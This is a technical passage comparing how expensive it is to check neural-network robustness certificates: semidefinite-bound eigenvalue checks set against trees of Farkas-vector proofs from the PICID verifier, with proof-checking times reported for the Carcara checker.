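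Checking a matrix with 1,285 rows takes about 700 million multiplications, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer using floating-point arithmetic. A careful checker would also have to limit the rounding error, or use exact fractions and take much longer. Raghunathan and colleagues' first bound needs 45 such checks for all images together. Their second needs up to nine per image, which should still take far less time than solving the semidefinite programs did.

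A Farkas leaf is easier to check than an eigenvalue, but a proof may need a very large number of leaves. The aircraft networks have only 300 ReLUs, yet for the queries that PICID solved on one core, Carcara took an average of 503 seconds to check a proof, nearly as long as the 631 seconds PICID took to find it. On the larger MNIST networks, checking took 18 seconds on average, probably because the proofs contained fewer splits.

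When the semidefinite bound succeeds, its certificate therefore probably takes less computation to check than a long tree of case splits. For the two-pixel network at mid-grey with ε = 0.10, checking one eigenvalue replaces checking three leaves. But a bound above zero provides no certificate, while a tree of Farkas vectors exists for every property that holds. Using semidefinite bounds to close some branches might make the tree much smaller. Isac and colleagues plan to extend their proofs to incomplete methods, though they don't mention semidefinite ones.
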